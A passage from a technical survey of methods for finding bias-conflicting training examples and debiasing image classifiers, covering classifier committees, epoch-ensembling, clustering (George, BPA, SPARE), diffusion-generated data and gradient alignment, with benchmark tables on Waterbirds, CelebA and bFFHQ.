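A single filtering network gave smaller and much less stable gains. On Dogs & Cats, the standard deviation between runs was 6.6 points with one network and 1.1 with five. Lee and colleagues explain this with heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction. One network recognised gender mainly by the lips and another by the eyebrows, so each missed some faces that another would have caught. The researchers also tried a stricter vote on bFFHQ, which removed nearly all the conflicting faces but also over 40% of the aligned ones, and accuracy fell to 70.0%.

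### Committees of classifiers

Combining several networks does not by itself prevent memorisation. Lee and colleagues also gave Learning from Failure five biased networks and averaged their predictions, without removing anything from the training data. This lowered accuracy on Colored MNIST from 76.8% to 66.7% and made no difference on bFFHQ. All five networks trained on the same conflicting examples throughout and gradually learned from them.

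LWBC, a 2022 method, trains a committee of biased classifiers. Ciranni and colleagues describe the committee as a bootstrap ensemble, in which each member trains on its own random sample of the training set. LWBC then trains a final model, weighting each example in proportion to the number of members that misclassify it. A standard bootstrap sample draws as many examples as the training set contains, with replacement, and misses any given example about 37% of the time. More than a third of such a committee would therefore be unable to memorise a particular conflicting image. Counting misclassifications also produces graded weights, whereas Just Train Twice places each example either in its error set or outside it.

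The evidence on LWBC is limited. Ciranni and colleagues report that it reaches 36.0% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard networks often misclassify, compared with 30.3% for ordinary training. They also list a score on BAR, but its mean and standard deviation are identical to those of an unrelated method, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

*Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) uses a similar committee as its biased model. On a medical dataset with 99% aligned images, its accuracy on conflicting test images was 81.2%, compared with 4.9% for ordinary training, 19.5% for Just Train Twice and 64.4% for Learning from Failure. Its advantage shrank when conflicting images were more common. With 95% of the training images aligned, Learning from Failure did better on conflicting images (86.4% against 73.6%)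 but worse on aligned ones, and the two methods' average accuracies across both groups were within about a point of each other. The method also changes how the final model learns from the biased one, so the committee may not account for all of the improvement.

### Averaging over epochs and checking against a peer

Zhao and colleagues combine two remedies. The simpler one, epoch-ensembling, avoids having to choose a stopping point by scoring the training examples after every epoch and averaging the scores. A conflicting example that the model misclassified for 30 epochs before memorising it still has a higher average than an aligned example that the model learned at once.

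The other remedy, peer-picking, changes the training itself. Two networks with the same architecture but different random starting points train side by side. For each example in a batch, each network counts as confident if it assigns the labelled class a probability above a threshold $\eta$. There are then three cases:

- If both networks are confident, the example is probably aligned, and both train on it as usual.
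- If neither is confident, the example may be conflicting, and both skip it.
- If only one is confident, that network may have memorised a conflicting example. It takes a step that increases its loss on the example, so as to forget it, and the other network skips it.

The final score is one minus the average of the two networks' probabilities, again averaged over epochs. Examples with a score of at least $\tau = 0.8$ count as conflicting.

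Zhao and colleagues computed the average precision of each scoring method so that they could compare methods without fixing a threshold. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, and reaches 100% if every conflicting example scores higher than every aligned one. Random scores would give about 2% on their Colored MNIST data and about 1% on their version of CelebA.

| First model | When the scores are taken | Colored MNIST | CelebA |
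|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | End of training | 27.0% | 13.3% |
| Ordinary training | Early stop, as in Just Train Twice | 45.6% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary training | Average over epochs | 53.8% | 46.5% |
| GCE | End of training | 37.0% | 27.8% |
| GCE | Average over epochs | 89.3% | 52.1% |
| One network, confident examples only | Average over epochs | 95.0% | 61.5% |
| Two networks with peer-picking | Average over epochs | 98.8% | 67.6% |

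With GCE, averaging over epochs more than doubles the average precision on Colored MNIST and nearly doubles it on CelebA. GCE evidently makes the network more biased, but much of the benefit is gone by the end of training. Adding a second network improves the result by 3.8 points on Colored MNIST and 6.1 on CelebA, which is less than the gain from switching from ordinary training to training only on confident examples. Using four networks instead of two adds only 0.2 points on Colored MNIST.

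With $\tau = 0.8$, the split of Colored MNIST had a precision of 99.9% and a recall of 84.8%. Precision and recall were 77.7% and 65.2% on a version of Waterbirds, and 79.1% and 50.0% on CelebA. The Waterbirds precision is not directly comparable to that of the error set in Just Train Twice, where fewer than half of the images conflict with the bias. Zhao and colleagues gave both classes the same number of training images, which removes the label imbalance that fills that error set with aligned waterbirds.

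In the second step, they trained a final model on this split with gradient alignment, a form of reweighting that adjusts the balance between the two parts during training. The average accuracy over the four groups was 86.1% on Waterbirds and 89.5% on CelebA, about nine and twelve points higher than with ordinary training. It was still 85.5% and 87.4% at the last epoch, so the result depends little on when the final model's training stops.

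### Anomaly detection and inferred environments

MoDAD, which Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses anomaly detection to find conflicting examples, treating aligned examples as normal and looking for training examples that deviate from them. This suits heavily biased data, where conflicting examples are rare and unlike the rest of their class. But mislabelled and blurred photographs are anomalies too, so MoDAD should be prone to the same kind of false alarm as a list of a model's errors. Ciranni and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 89.4% for MoDAD and 83.8% for Just Train Twice. On the conflicting faces of bFFHQ, they report accuracies of 68.3% and 62.2%. Four of MoDAD's five authors also wrote the paper with this comparison.

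Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, appeared in the same year as Just Train Twice. As Liu and colleagues describe it, EIIL also starts from the errors of an ordinary model, but uses them to infer group labels and then trains a model that is invariant to those labels. The inferred groups serve as environments, and the aim is to learn a representation that works well in all of them. A background rule that holds in one environment but fails in another does not meet that requirement.

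Zhao and colleagues compare EIIL with other methods on images of digits with two colour biases, one on the left of the image and one on the right. Average accuracy over the four combinations of aligned and conflicting colours was 69.7% for EIIL, 52.0% for Learning from Failure and 77.5% for their own method. On digits where both colours conflicted with the label, EIIL scored 10.9%, about what guessing among ten digits would give, and no method exceeded 25%. Zhao and colleagues took the EIIL result from an earlier paper and did not run the method themselves.

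### Diffusing DeBias

All these methods train the biased model on real images and try to limit the influence of those that conflict with the bias. Diffusing DeBias trains it only on generated images, so the model cannot memorise real conflicting images.

The generator is a diffusion model. To train it, Ciranni and colleagues add random noise to each image over up to 1,000 steps, and a network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and repeatedly subtract the network's prediction. The network also receives the class label, so it can produce images of a chosen class. Diffusion models reproduce the biases of their training data, which is normally a weakness, but this method relies on it. Ciranni and colleagues expect that when at least 95% of a class shares the bias attribute, the generator mostly learns the biased version of the class. For example, the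 waterbirds it generates should nearly always be on water.

A technique called classifier-free guidance can strengthen the link to the class. The network learns to predict noise both with and without the label $y$. At each generation step $t$, with $x_t$ as the current noisy image, the procedure combines the two predictions:

$$\epsilon_t = (1 + w)\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - w\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t).$$

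With $w = 0$, the model uses only the prediction made with the label. Larger values exaggerate whatever distinguishes the class from images in general, including its usual background, and reduce variety. The setting had limited influence on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy with the two-step version was 87.9% at $w = 0$, 90.8% at $w = 1$ and 89.3% at $w = 2$.

Ciranni and colleagues draw 1,000 images per class from the trained generator. Two people checked whether these images showed the bias, and an image-captioning model described them, often mentioning land or water alongside the bird for the Waterbirds classes. A classifier pretrained on ImageNet is then trained on the generated images with ordinary cross-entropy for 50 or 100 epochs. It doesn't need to be stopped at a particular point, because fitting the generated images closely does not teach it the labels of the real ones. However,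 the generator did train on the real conflicting images and could in principle reproduce some of them.

The last step of the split applies this classifier to the real training images. An image counts as conflicting if the classifier gets it wrong and its loss is also unusually high:

$$\hat c_i = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \hat y_i \neq y_i \ \text{ and } \ \ell_i > \mu + \gamma \sigma, \qquad \text{otherwise } \hat c_i = 0.$$

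Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted class, $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the loss over the training set. The multiplier $\gamma$ is 3 in the main experiments. Without the second condition, the rule selects every misclassified training example, as in Just Train Twice.

The loss threshold builds in an assumption that conflicting images are rare. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, at most $1/(1 + \gamma^2)$ of any set of numbers can lie $\gamma$ or more standard deviations above the mean. For $\gamma = 3$, the rule can therefore flag at most 10% of the training set. This limit does no harm on benchmarks with at most 5% conflicting images, but data with a milder bias would require a smaller $\gamma$.

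The two-step version of Diffusing DeBias runs group DRO on this split. The end-to-end version freezes the classifier and uses its loss in the Learning from Failure weight formula, in place of the GCE network's loss. Because the classifier is frozen, its loss on an image that conflicts with the bias stays high throughout training.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | BAR, average | bFFHQ, conflicting faces | ImageNet-A, average |
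|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 51.9% | 60.1% | 30.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% | – |
| Just Train Twice | 83.8% | 68.5% | 62.2% | – |
| MoDAD | 89.4% | 69.8% | 68.3% | – |
| Diffusing DeBias, two-step | 90.8% | 70.4% | 74.7% | 39.8% |
| Diffusing DeBias, end-to-end | 91.6% | 72.8% | 70.9% | 37.5% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 91.4% | – | – | – |

In the bFFHQ version used for this comparison, 99.5% of the faces are aligned, which leaves 96 conflicting ones. Just Train Twice gains only two points over ordinary training on this dataset, while the two-step version of Diffusing DeBias gains more than 14. This fits the idea that memorisation does the most damage when conflicting examples are fewest.

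The lead over the best earlier methods is smaller. On bFFHQ, ETF-Debias had already reached 73.6%. Diffusing DeBias is about one point higher, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points over three runs. On Waterbirds, its two versions are one to two points above MoDAD, which has a standard deviation of 1.7. The end-to-end version matches group DRO without using group labels. Liu and colleagues needed a validation set with group labels to tune Just Train Twice, whereas Ciranni and colleagues used no validation set for regularisation. But Ciranni and colleagues use different learning rates, weight penalties and training lengths for each dataset, so someone with new data would still have to find suitable values.

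Training the generator takes most of the time. On bFFHQ, it took about 14 hours on one NVIDIA A30 graphics card, even though Ciranni and colleagues had shrunk the images to 64 × 64 pixels. Judging by the number of training steps, Waterbirds would take between ten and eleven hours and BAR about five. A bias that shows only in fine detail might disappear from images generated at 64 × 64 pixels. Ciranni and colleagues also warn that image quality may suffer if the training set is very small.

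The method does not need many generated images. With only 100 generated Waterbirds images, the two-step version reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. Generating fewer images saves little, however, because the generator has to be trained either way.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Extra training | Added settings |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping (Just Train Twice) | One shortened run | Number of epochs $T$ |
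| GCE (Learning from Failure) | A second network alongside the final one, for the whole run | Exponent $q$ |
| BiasEnsemble | Five short runs, 5,000 updates on top of the 50,000 of Learning from Failure | Number of networks, length of their runs, confidence threshold, votes needed |
| LWBC | A committee of classifiers | Size of the committee |
| Peer-picking with epoch-ensembling | Two networks for a full run, plus repeated scoring of the training set | Thresholds $\eta$ and $\tau$ |
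| Diffusing DeBias | Several hours for the generator, then a classifier on the generated images | Length of generator training, guidance $w$, number of images, multiplier $\gamma$ |

A method with more settings does not always need more tuning. BiasEnsemble adds four settings, but Lee and colleagues used the same values on all their datasets. When they varied the confidence threshold between 0.9 and 0.999, accuracy on bFFHQ stayed between 72.3% and 75.1%, always above Learning from Failure alone. Just Train Twice adds only one setting, $T$, to its first run, but a poor choice of $T$ spoils the error set. Peer-picking falls between the two, since $\tau$ was 0.8 throughout but $\eta$ ranged from 0.1 for corrupted photographs in ten classes to 0.9 for the two-class datasets.

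Epoch-ensembling is the easiest of these remedies to add to an existing pipeline. It needs one extra pass over the training set after each epoch but no further training, and it works with either an ordinary first model or a GCE network. On CelebA, averaging an ordinary model's scores did about as well as early stopping, without the need to choose a stopping point.

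## Splitting the data by clustering features

A second family of methods clusters training examples by their features, the numbers that a trained network computes in its last layer before the output. If the network relies on the background, a waterbird on land has different features from a waterbird on water, so a clustering algorithm can separate them. These methods then use the clusters in place of the true groups. Clustering can divide each class into as many parts as seem to fit the data, whereas an error set divides the training data into only two.

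Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, checked whether features separate in this way on CelebA. They trained a network for 100 epochs to recognise blond hair, without gender labels. When they plotted the features, faces that shared both hair colour and gender lay close together.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) also gives a general reason to expect some separation. A classifier's prediction depends only on the features, so if two groups in the same class had the same distribution of features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the distributions differ, and a larger gap implies a clearer difference. But this argument covers only the direction in feature space that changes the prediction. The features may differ far more in other directions,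 and a clustering algorithm may split the data along those instead.

### George: clusters as groups for group DRO

Sohoni and colleagues call their method George. It needs no group labels at any stage:

1. Train an ordinary model on the class labels.
2. Compress its features to one or two dimensions.
3. Cluster the examples of each class separately.
4. Train a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keep the epoch with the best accuracy on the worst validation cluster.

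The silhouette score determines the number of clusters. For an example with average distance $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other cluster, the score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, which is close to one for tight, well-separated clusters. Sohoni and colleagues tried two to ten clusters per class. Standard algorithms often missed the small clusters that tend to matter here, so when the features were two-dimensional, the researchers also tried splitting each cluster into five. They kept a new piece if its score improved and it was not too small.

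They then compared the clusters with the true groups. The table gives the precision and recall of the cluster that best matches each rare group. All runs reached at least these values.

| Rare group | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 19% | 91% |
| Landbirds on water | 33% | 93% |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 14% | 88% |
| Blond men, with features from a general pretrained network | 93% | 68% |

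For waterbirds on land and blond men, the first and third rows look much like the error sets of Just Train Twice. This is because, on Waterbirds and CelebA, the silhouette score was higher for a one-dimensional summary of the features, their position relative to the decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering this number essentially picks the examples that the first model got wrong or nearly wrong. George's results on these two datasets are therefore weak evidence about clustering in a richer feature space.

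Clustering within each class still makes a difference for landbirds on water. By the counts given earlier, the error set of Just Train Twice contains only about 38% of them, because the first model classifies most of them correctly. George's cluster contains at least 93%, because it also includes images the model classified correctly by a small margin, but it has many false positives.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3% on CelebA. Sohoni and colleagues then replaced the CelebA features with those of BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection. The new clusters separated men from women much better, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%.

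However, BiT features did worse than the model's own features on every other dataset. On a version of MNIST where the digit 8 is rare, the 8s never formed their own cluster. The silhouette score was lower for BiT even on CelebA, so it didn't help in choosing between the two kinds of features, and someone without group labels would have had no sign that they should switch.

### Weighting clusters by size and loss

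Seo and colleagues call their clusters bias pseudo-attributes, and their method is usually abbreviated BPA. They first train a base model for 100 epochs with the ordinary loss, then run k-means with $K = 8$ on its features within each class. K-means places $K$ centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

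The clusters stay fixed while a new model trains on all the data. The weight of every example in cluster $k$ is

$$\omega_k = \frac{L_k}{N_k},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of examples in the cluster and $L_k$ is their average loss under the new model. Because this loss changes throughout training, the method updates the weight at every step by a moving average with $m = 0.3$:

$$\omega_k \leftarrow (1 - m)\,\omega_k + m\,\frac{L_k}{N_k}.$$

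Within each batch, it then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

Suppose a class has a large, easy cluster of 900 images with an average loss of 0.2 and a small, hard cluster of 100 images with an average loss of 1.0. The weights are $0.2/900 \approx 0.00022$ and $1.0/100 = 0.01$, so an image in the small cluster counts 45 times as much as one in the large cluster. If the small cluster's loss then falls to 0.5, its weight drops to $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.005 = 0.0085$ in one step and is close to 0.005 after about ten steps.

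The table shows what each factor contributes in this invented case, next to what Seo and colleagues measured on CelebA when they turned on the factors one at a time. Their target was blond hair and their bias attribute was gender.

| Weighting | Invented case: small-cluster image relative to large | Invented case: small cluster's share of total weight | CelebA, average over groups | CelebA, worst group |
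|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | 80.4% | 41.0% |
| Loss only | 5 | 36% | 83.9% | 57.4% |
| Size only | 9 | 50% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| Size and loss | 45 | 83% | 90.2% | 82.5% |

On CelebA, weighting clusters by size alone raised worst-group accuracy by 35.5 points, and including their loss added another six. Group DRO with true gender labels reached 87.9%.

Each of the $N_k$ examples in a cluster has weight $L_k / N_k$, so the cluster's total weight is $L_k$, regardless of its size. Apart from the moving average and the rescaling, each training step therefore follows the gradient of $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k L_k^2$. This objective lies between the plain sum of the cluster losses, which weighting by size alone would give, and the largest cluster loss, which group DRO minimises. It gives hard clusters more weight than easy ones but still includes every cluster.

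The loss factor keeps small, easy clusters from getting too much weight. If the invented class also had an easy cluster of 100 images with an average loss of 0.2, weighting by size alone would give it as much total weight as the hard cluster. With both factors, it gets a fifth as much. The size factor keeps a small cluster from losing its extra weight as soon as the model has learned it. Once all the losses are equal, an image in a cluster of 100 still counts nine times as much as one in a cluster of 900.

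Part of BPA's gain comes from balancing the classes, because every class has the same number of clusters and so receives a similar total weight. Seo and colleagues also tested weighting each example only by the size of its class. For blond hair, this reached a worst-group accuracy of 53.6%, which accounts for about 30% of BPA's gain. Across 26 CelebA attributes that correlate with gender, the mean worst-group accuracy was 36.8% for ordinary training, 50.4% for George, 58.0% for class weighting, 67.8% for BPA and 68.0% for group DRO. Class weighting, which uses no clustering, therefore achieved about two thirds of BPA's mean improvement across these attributes.

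On Waterbirds, BPA raised worst-group accuracy from 62.4% to 71.4%, closing about half the gap to group DRO's 80.8%. Both methods used a ResNet-18, which is smaller than the ResNet-50 in most Waterbirds experiments, so the group DRO result is also well below the 91.4% that Liu and colleagues list. BPA may fall short partly because the rarest group is so small. With eight clusters, the 1,113 waterbirds average about 139 images per cluster, and the 56 waterbirds on land could easily end up inside a larger cluster.

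On CelebA, accuracy averaged over the groups stopped improving at $K = 4$ clusters and stayed stable for larger values. Seo and colleagues did not report how worst-group accuracy changed with $K$, and it could be more sensitive. Too few clusters would merge aligned and conflicting examples, while extra clusters mostly subdivide a group. Subdividing a group increases its total weight, but evidently not enough to affect average accuracy here. Since the procedure uses no information about a particular bias, Seo and colleagues could also run it unchanged on data with several biases or none.

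### SPARE: clustering after one or two epochs

SPARE (short for "separate early and resample") skips the long base training and clusters the network's outputs almost at once. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023) justify this with a theoretical analysis in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. They describe each example as the sum of a class feature $v_c$, a bias feature $v_s$ and random noise, and study a two-layer network with two classes, $c = 1$ and $c = -1$. Early in training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. The two features then contribute to its output in proportion to

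$$c\,\|v_c\|^2\, \frac{n_c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad c\,\|v_s\|^2\, \frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n},$$

and both contributions grow steadily with the number of training steps. Here $n_c$ is the size of the class, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of its examples with bias feature $s$, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number of examples with the same bias feature in the other class. A bias feature therefore has more influence if it is strong and if it occurs almost exclusively in one class.

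The group sizes of Waterbirds illustrate this. If positive outputs mean "landbird" and bird and background have the same strength, a land background contributes $(3{,}498 - 56)/4{,}795 \approx 0.72$ and a water background contributes $-(1{,}057 - 184)/4{,}795 \approx -0.18$. The table omits noise and a constant that shifts the outputs.

| Group | From the bird | From the background | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
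| Landbirds on land | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.49 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.77 | −0.18 | 0.59 |
| Waterbirds on land | −0.23 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Waterbirds on water | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.41 |

In this calculation, the network misclassifies only the waterbirds on land, so an error set would miss all the landbirds on water. This is close to what happened with Just Train Twice. But within each class, the two backgrounds are 0.90 apart, so clustering each class separately can find both conflicting groups.

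Yang and colleagues also derive when the network later neglects the class feature. Once the linear phase ends, the contribution of the class feature on aligned examples is at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s / R_c$, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the noise-to-strength ratios of the bias and class features. If the background is much less noisy than the bird, the output on aligned images depends almost entirely on the background. Real networks are deeper than the one in the proofs, so the evidence that the clusters are useful comes from the experiments.

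The algorithm clusters the outputs for each class, using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters. It then samples training examples from small clusters more often, with probability proportional to one over the cluster's size, raised to a power that also depends on the silhouette score. This sampling doesn't change the length of an epoch, unlike the repetition in Just Train Twice.

Yang and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

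| Method | Colored MNIST, five classes | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| George | 76.4% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 35.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 83.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 75.2% |

UrbanCars is a dataset of cars with two biases, the background and an object beside the car. SPARE has higher accuracy than every other method, including group DRO, in every column. But it used group labels on the validation set to decide whether to cluster after the first or the second epoch, so the pipeline was not fully label-free.

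Yang and colleagues used SPARE's Waterbirds clusters with other training methods to separate the effect of the clusters from that of the sampling. Group DRO on these clusters reached 87.6%, 11.4 points above George and only 2.3 below group DRO with true groups. The repetition step of Just Train Twice reached 86.2% with the clusters and 83.1% with its own error set, but both figures vary by more than three points between runs. SPARE's own sampling scored four points higher than group DRO on the same clusters, so the clusters and the sampling both contribute.

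On CelebA, the groups inferred by Just Train Twice and EIIL mainly matched blond hair, which is the class itself, while those inferred by SPARE mainly matched gender. The match with blond hair is consistent with the CelebA error set, which consists mostly of blond people.

A test on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes and no bias labels, comes closer to practical use. Yang and colleagues inspected the clusters by eye after epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. By epoch 8, the insect class had split into images with and without green leaves, and the network often mistook frogs for insects. They trained this network from scratch, which probably explains why the split appeared later than in the pretrained networks. To measure the effect, they labelled the backgrounds of both classes by hand. SPARE's split had a recall of 92.8% for the conflicting images, against 85.4% for George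 and 82.6% for Just Train Twice. Accuracy on the conflicting frogs rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. However, every percentage reported for these frogs is a multiple of 1/26, which suggests a very small test group. If it has only 26 images, the gain is three more frogs classified correctly.

### Distance to the class centre

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (December 2025) replace the clustering algorithm with a single comparison. They average the features of each class to get its centre, and suspect an example of conflicting with the bias if it lies closer to the centre of another class than to that of its own. These are the examples a classifier would get wrong if it assigned each one to the nearest class centre, so the method falls between clustering and methods that use a classifier's errors.

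They show when the rule works in a model with two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The features of an example are $(Ba, y)$ plus noise in other dimensions. The bias attribute $a$ equals $y$ with probability $\rho$ and $-y$ otherwise, and $B$ is its strength relative to the class feature. The centre of class $y$ is then $((2\rho - 1)By,\ y)$. Subtracting the squared distance to the other centre from the squared distance to an example's own centre gives

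$$d = -4\left[\,1 + (2\rho - 1)B^2\, a y\,\right].$$

For an aligned example, $ay = 1$ and $d$ is always negative, so the example is closer to its own centre. For a conflicting example, $ay = -1$, and $d$ is positive exactly when $(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1$. The strength $B$ must therefore exceed about 1.05 when 95% of examples are aligned, and about 2.24 when 60% are. Li and colleagues accordingly name weaker biases as a limitation of their method.

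Their second step leaves the network unchanged. For each class, they average the centres of the two parts with equal weight to estimate where the class would lie without the bias. They then learn a scaling factor and a shift for each feature that move all examples of a class towards this point. This should shrink the features that carry the bias while keeping those that carry the class. Finally, they retrain the output layer on equal numbers of examples from the two parts. Learning the scaling factors and shifts took one to fifteen seconds, depending on the dataset, once the features had been computed.

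On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% with ordinary training, 87.9% with the transformation alone, 86.9% with balanced retraining alone and 91.4% with both. When Li and colleagues learned the transformation from random examples instead of the two parts, accuracy was only 74.0%, so the split matters. Over ten runs, the full method averaged 91.1%. It beat the published results of Just Train Twice by 4.4 points on Waterbirds, 3.2 on CelebA, 0.5 on MultiNLI and 10.2 on CivilComments. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 60.4% for Just Train Twice.

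Li and colleagues learned the transformation with data from the validation set, without using bias labels. But the Waterbirds validation set is balanced between the two backgrounds. A practitioner whose validation data have the same skew as the training data would have far fewer conflicting examples.

### When clusters follow something else

Clustering is not guaranteed to find groups that correspond to a shortcut. In George's experiments on rare 8s, 60% of the runs split the 7s into two clusters by handwriting style, and one of these clusters often contained 7s with a bar through the stem. This split was somewhat useful because accuracy on the barred 7s was below 90%, but it was unrelated to the rare 8s.

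George found both useful and irrelevant clusters in the ISIC skin cancer dataset. Almost half of the benign images show a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. George separated images with and without a patch more than 99% of the time, though it often divided the patches further by colour. In 70% of the runs, it also found a cluster of benign images in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy. The model did worse on this group, which nobody had labelled for the experiment.

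However, finding the right groups did not improve the classifier on ISIC. On images without a patch, the area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) was 0.922 with ordinary training and 0.912 with George. Group DRO with the true patch labels reached only 0.923. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these images are inherently harder to classify, in which case reweighting cannot help much.

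Irrelevant clusters can also do harm if group DRO concentrates on one of them, and Sohoni and colleagues found that very small clusters can make training unstable. On CelebA, the standard version of George did worse than group DRO with the two classes as groups, and worse than group DRO with random groups within each class. A single bad cluster should affect BPA less, because every cluster keeps some weight.

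### Long base training or early stopping

BPA trains its first model for 100 epochs on every dataset, without early stopping. On CelebA, that is about 64,000 updates, 50 times as many as in the first run of Just Train Twice.

Memorising an image removes it from a model's errors but doesn't necessarily remove the bias from the model's features. A network that has memorised a waterbird on land classifies that image correctly, but its features can still contain the land background, because the network uses the background to classify thousands of other images. Seo and colleagues' CelebA model still separated men from women after 100 epochs, which was ample time to memorise the blond men.

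SPARE clusters the model's outputs, which in a two-class problem amount to little more than its confidence in one class. Once the output for every training example is close to its label, the outputs no longer separate examples that follow the bias from those that don't, so SPARE has to split the data early in training, as Just Train Twice does. George trains its first models for longer, 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, but with the same strong $\ell_2$ penalty as in the group DRO experiments, which limits memorisation.

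None of these papers compares early and late clustering with the same features and the same second step. SPARE's lead over George on Waterbirds supports clustering outputs early over clustering a one-dimensional summary late, but it doesn't show whether BPA's full features would also work better after two epochs. Stopping early takes much less compute than a long first run, which takes as much as training another model. However, finding the right epoch to stop has usually required validation examples with group labels, while the length of a long run needs no careful tuning.

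## Reweighting, resampling and retraining on the estimated split

The first step produces a list of examples suspected of conflicting with the bias, a set of clusters, or a score for every training example. The second step has to use this output to produce a classifier that no longer relies on the bias. It can retrain the whole network on reweighted examples, retrain only the last layer, or remove parts of the trained network without changing the remaining weights.

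### Weighting the loss or changing the sample

The simplest method gives each example a fixed weight $w_i$ and minimises $\sum_i w_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$. Just Train Twice gives examples in the error set a weight of $\lambda$ and all others a weight of one. Resampling leaves the loss unweighted and draws example $i$ with probability $w_i / \sum_j w_j$. Averaged over random batches, the gradients of the two methods point in the same direction, so both methods have the same objective.

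Reweighting and resampling produce very different individual batches, though. The Waterbirds error set has 257 images that count 100 times each, including 49 waterbirds on land. If the weights apply to the loss, slightly more than half of all batches of 64 contain none of these 49 images. When one does appear, its loss is multiplied by 100 and can dominate the update. With resampling, a typical batch contains about ten of them at normal weight, so the updates are steadier. An, Ying and Zhu argued in 2021 that resampling outperforms reweighting when networks train on random batches. Just Train Twice repeats images instead of scaling their loss, so it already has this advantage.

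Neither method needs a perfect split, because unflagged examples stay in the training data. Both need a reasonable weight, and they don't add variety, so the ten waterbirds on land in each batch come from the same 49 photographs.

### Why heavy weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that example weights affect a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades as training continues if the network can fit all the training data.

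The shape of the cross-entropy loss gives a simple explanation. With two classes, let the margin $m$ be the network's output for the correct class minus its output for the other one. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ when the margin is large. A weight $w$ then gives

$$w\, e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}.$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. That matters a lot when typical margins are around 5, but hardly at all when they are around 50. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep reducing its loss by increasing all its margins, so the weights gradually stop mattering.

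Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyze this effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) adds the caveat that the earlier demonstrations all used losses with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy.

Early stopping ends training while the margins are still small, and a strong $\ell_2$ penalty keeps them from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that $\ell_2$ regularisation and batch normalisation restored some of the effect of the example weights, while dropout did not. They found this remedy unsatisfying because practitioners must tune a penalty on the network's weights to control the influence of its examples. The large penalties in Just Train Twice and group DRO on Waterbirds fit this account.

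### Gradient alignment

Gradient alignment adjusts the weights throughout training so that their effect does not fade. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment*, measure how strongly an example pulls on the network by the size of the loss gradient at its outputs, which is $2(1 - p)$ if the network assigns probability $p$ to the correct class. In each batch, they add up these values for the examples flagged as conflicting, $C$, and for the rest, $A$. Every example in $A$ then gets the weight

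$$r = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} (1 - p_i)}{\gamma \sum_{i \in A} (1 - p_i)},$$

and examples in $C$ keep a weight of one. With the balance setting $\gamma = 1$, the two sets have equal total influence on every update.

Suppose a batch has 98 aligned and 2 conflicting examples. At the start, every $p$ is 0.1 and $r = 2/98 \approx 0.02$, the same weight that balancing by group size would give. Later, the network has memorised the two conflicting examples ($p = 0.999$), while the aligned ones average $p = 0.95$. The sums of $1 - p$ are then 0.002 for the conflicting examples and 4.9 for the aligned ones. With the old weight of 0.02, the aligned examples would have 50 times as much influence as the conflicting ones. Gradient alignment lowers their weight to 0.0004, which makes the two groups' influence equal.

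Zhao and colleagues compared this with plain reweighting, using both true bias labels and their own estimated split. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test data at the best and last epochs. In the Colored MNIST data, 98% of examples are aligned with the bias.

| Second step | Split | Colored MNIST, best / last | Waterbirds, best / last | CelebA, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | True | 87.9% / 79.2% | 86.0% / 78.8% | 90.7% / 82.8% |
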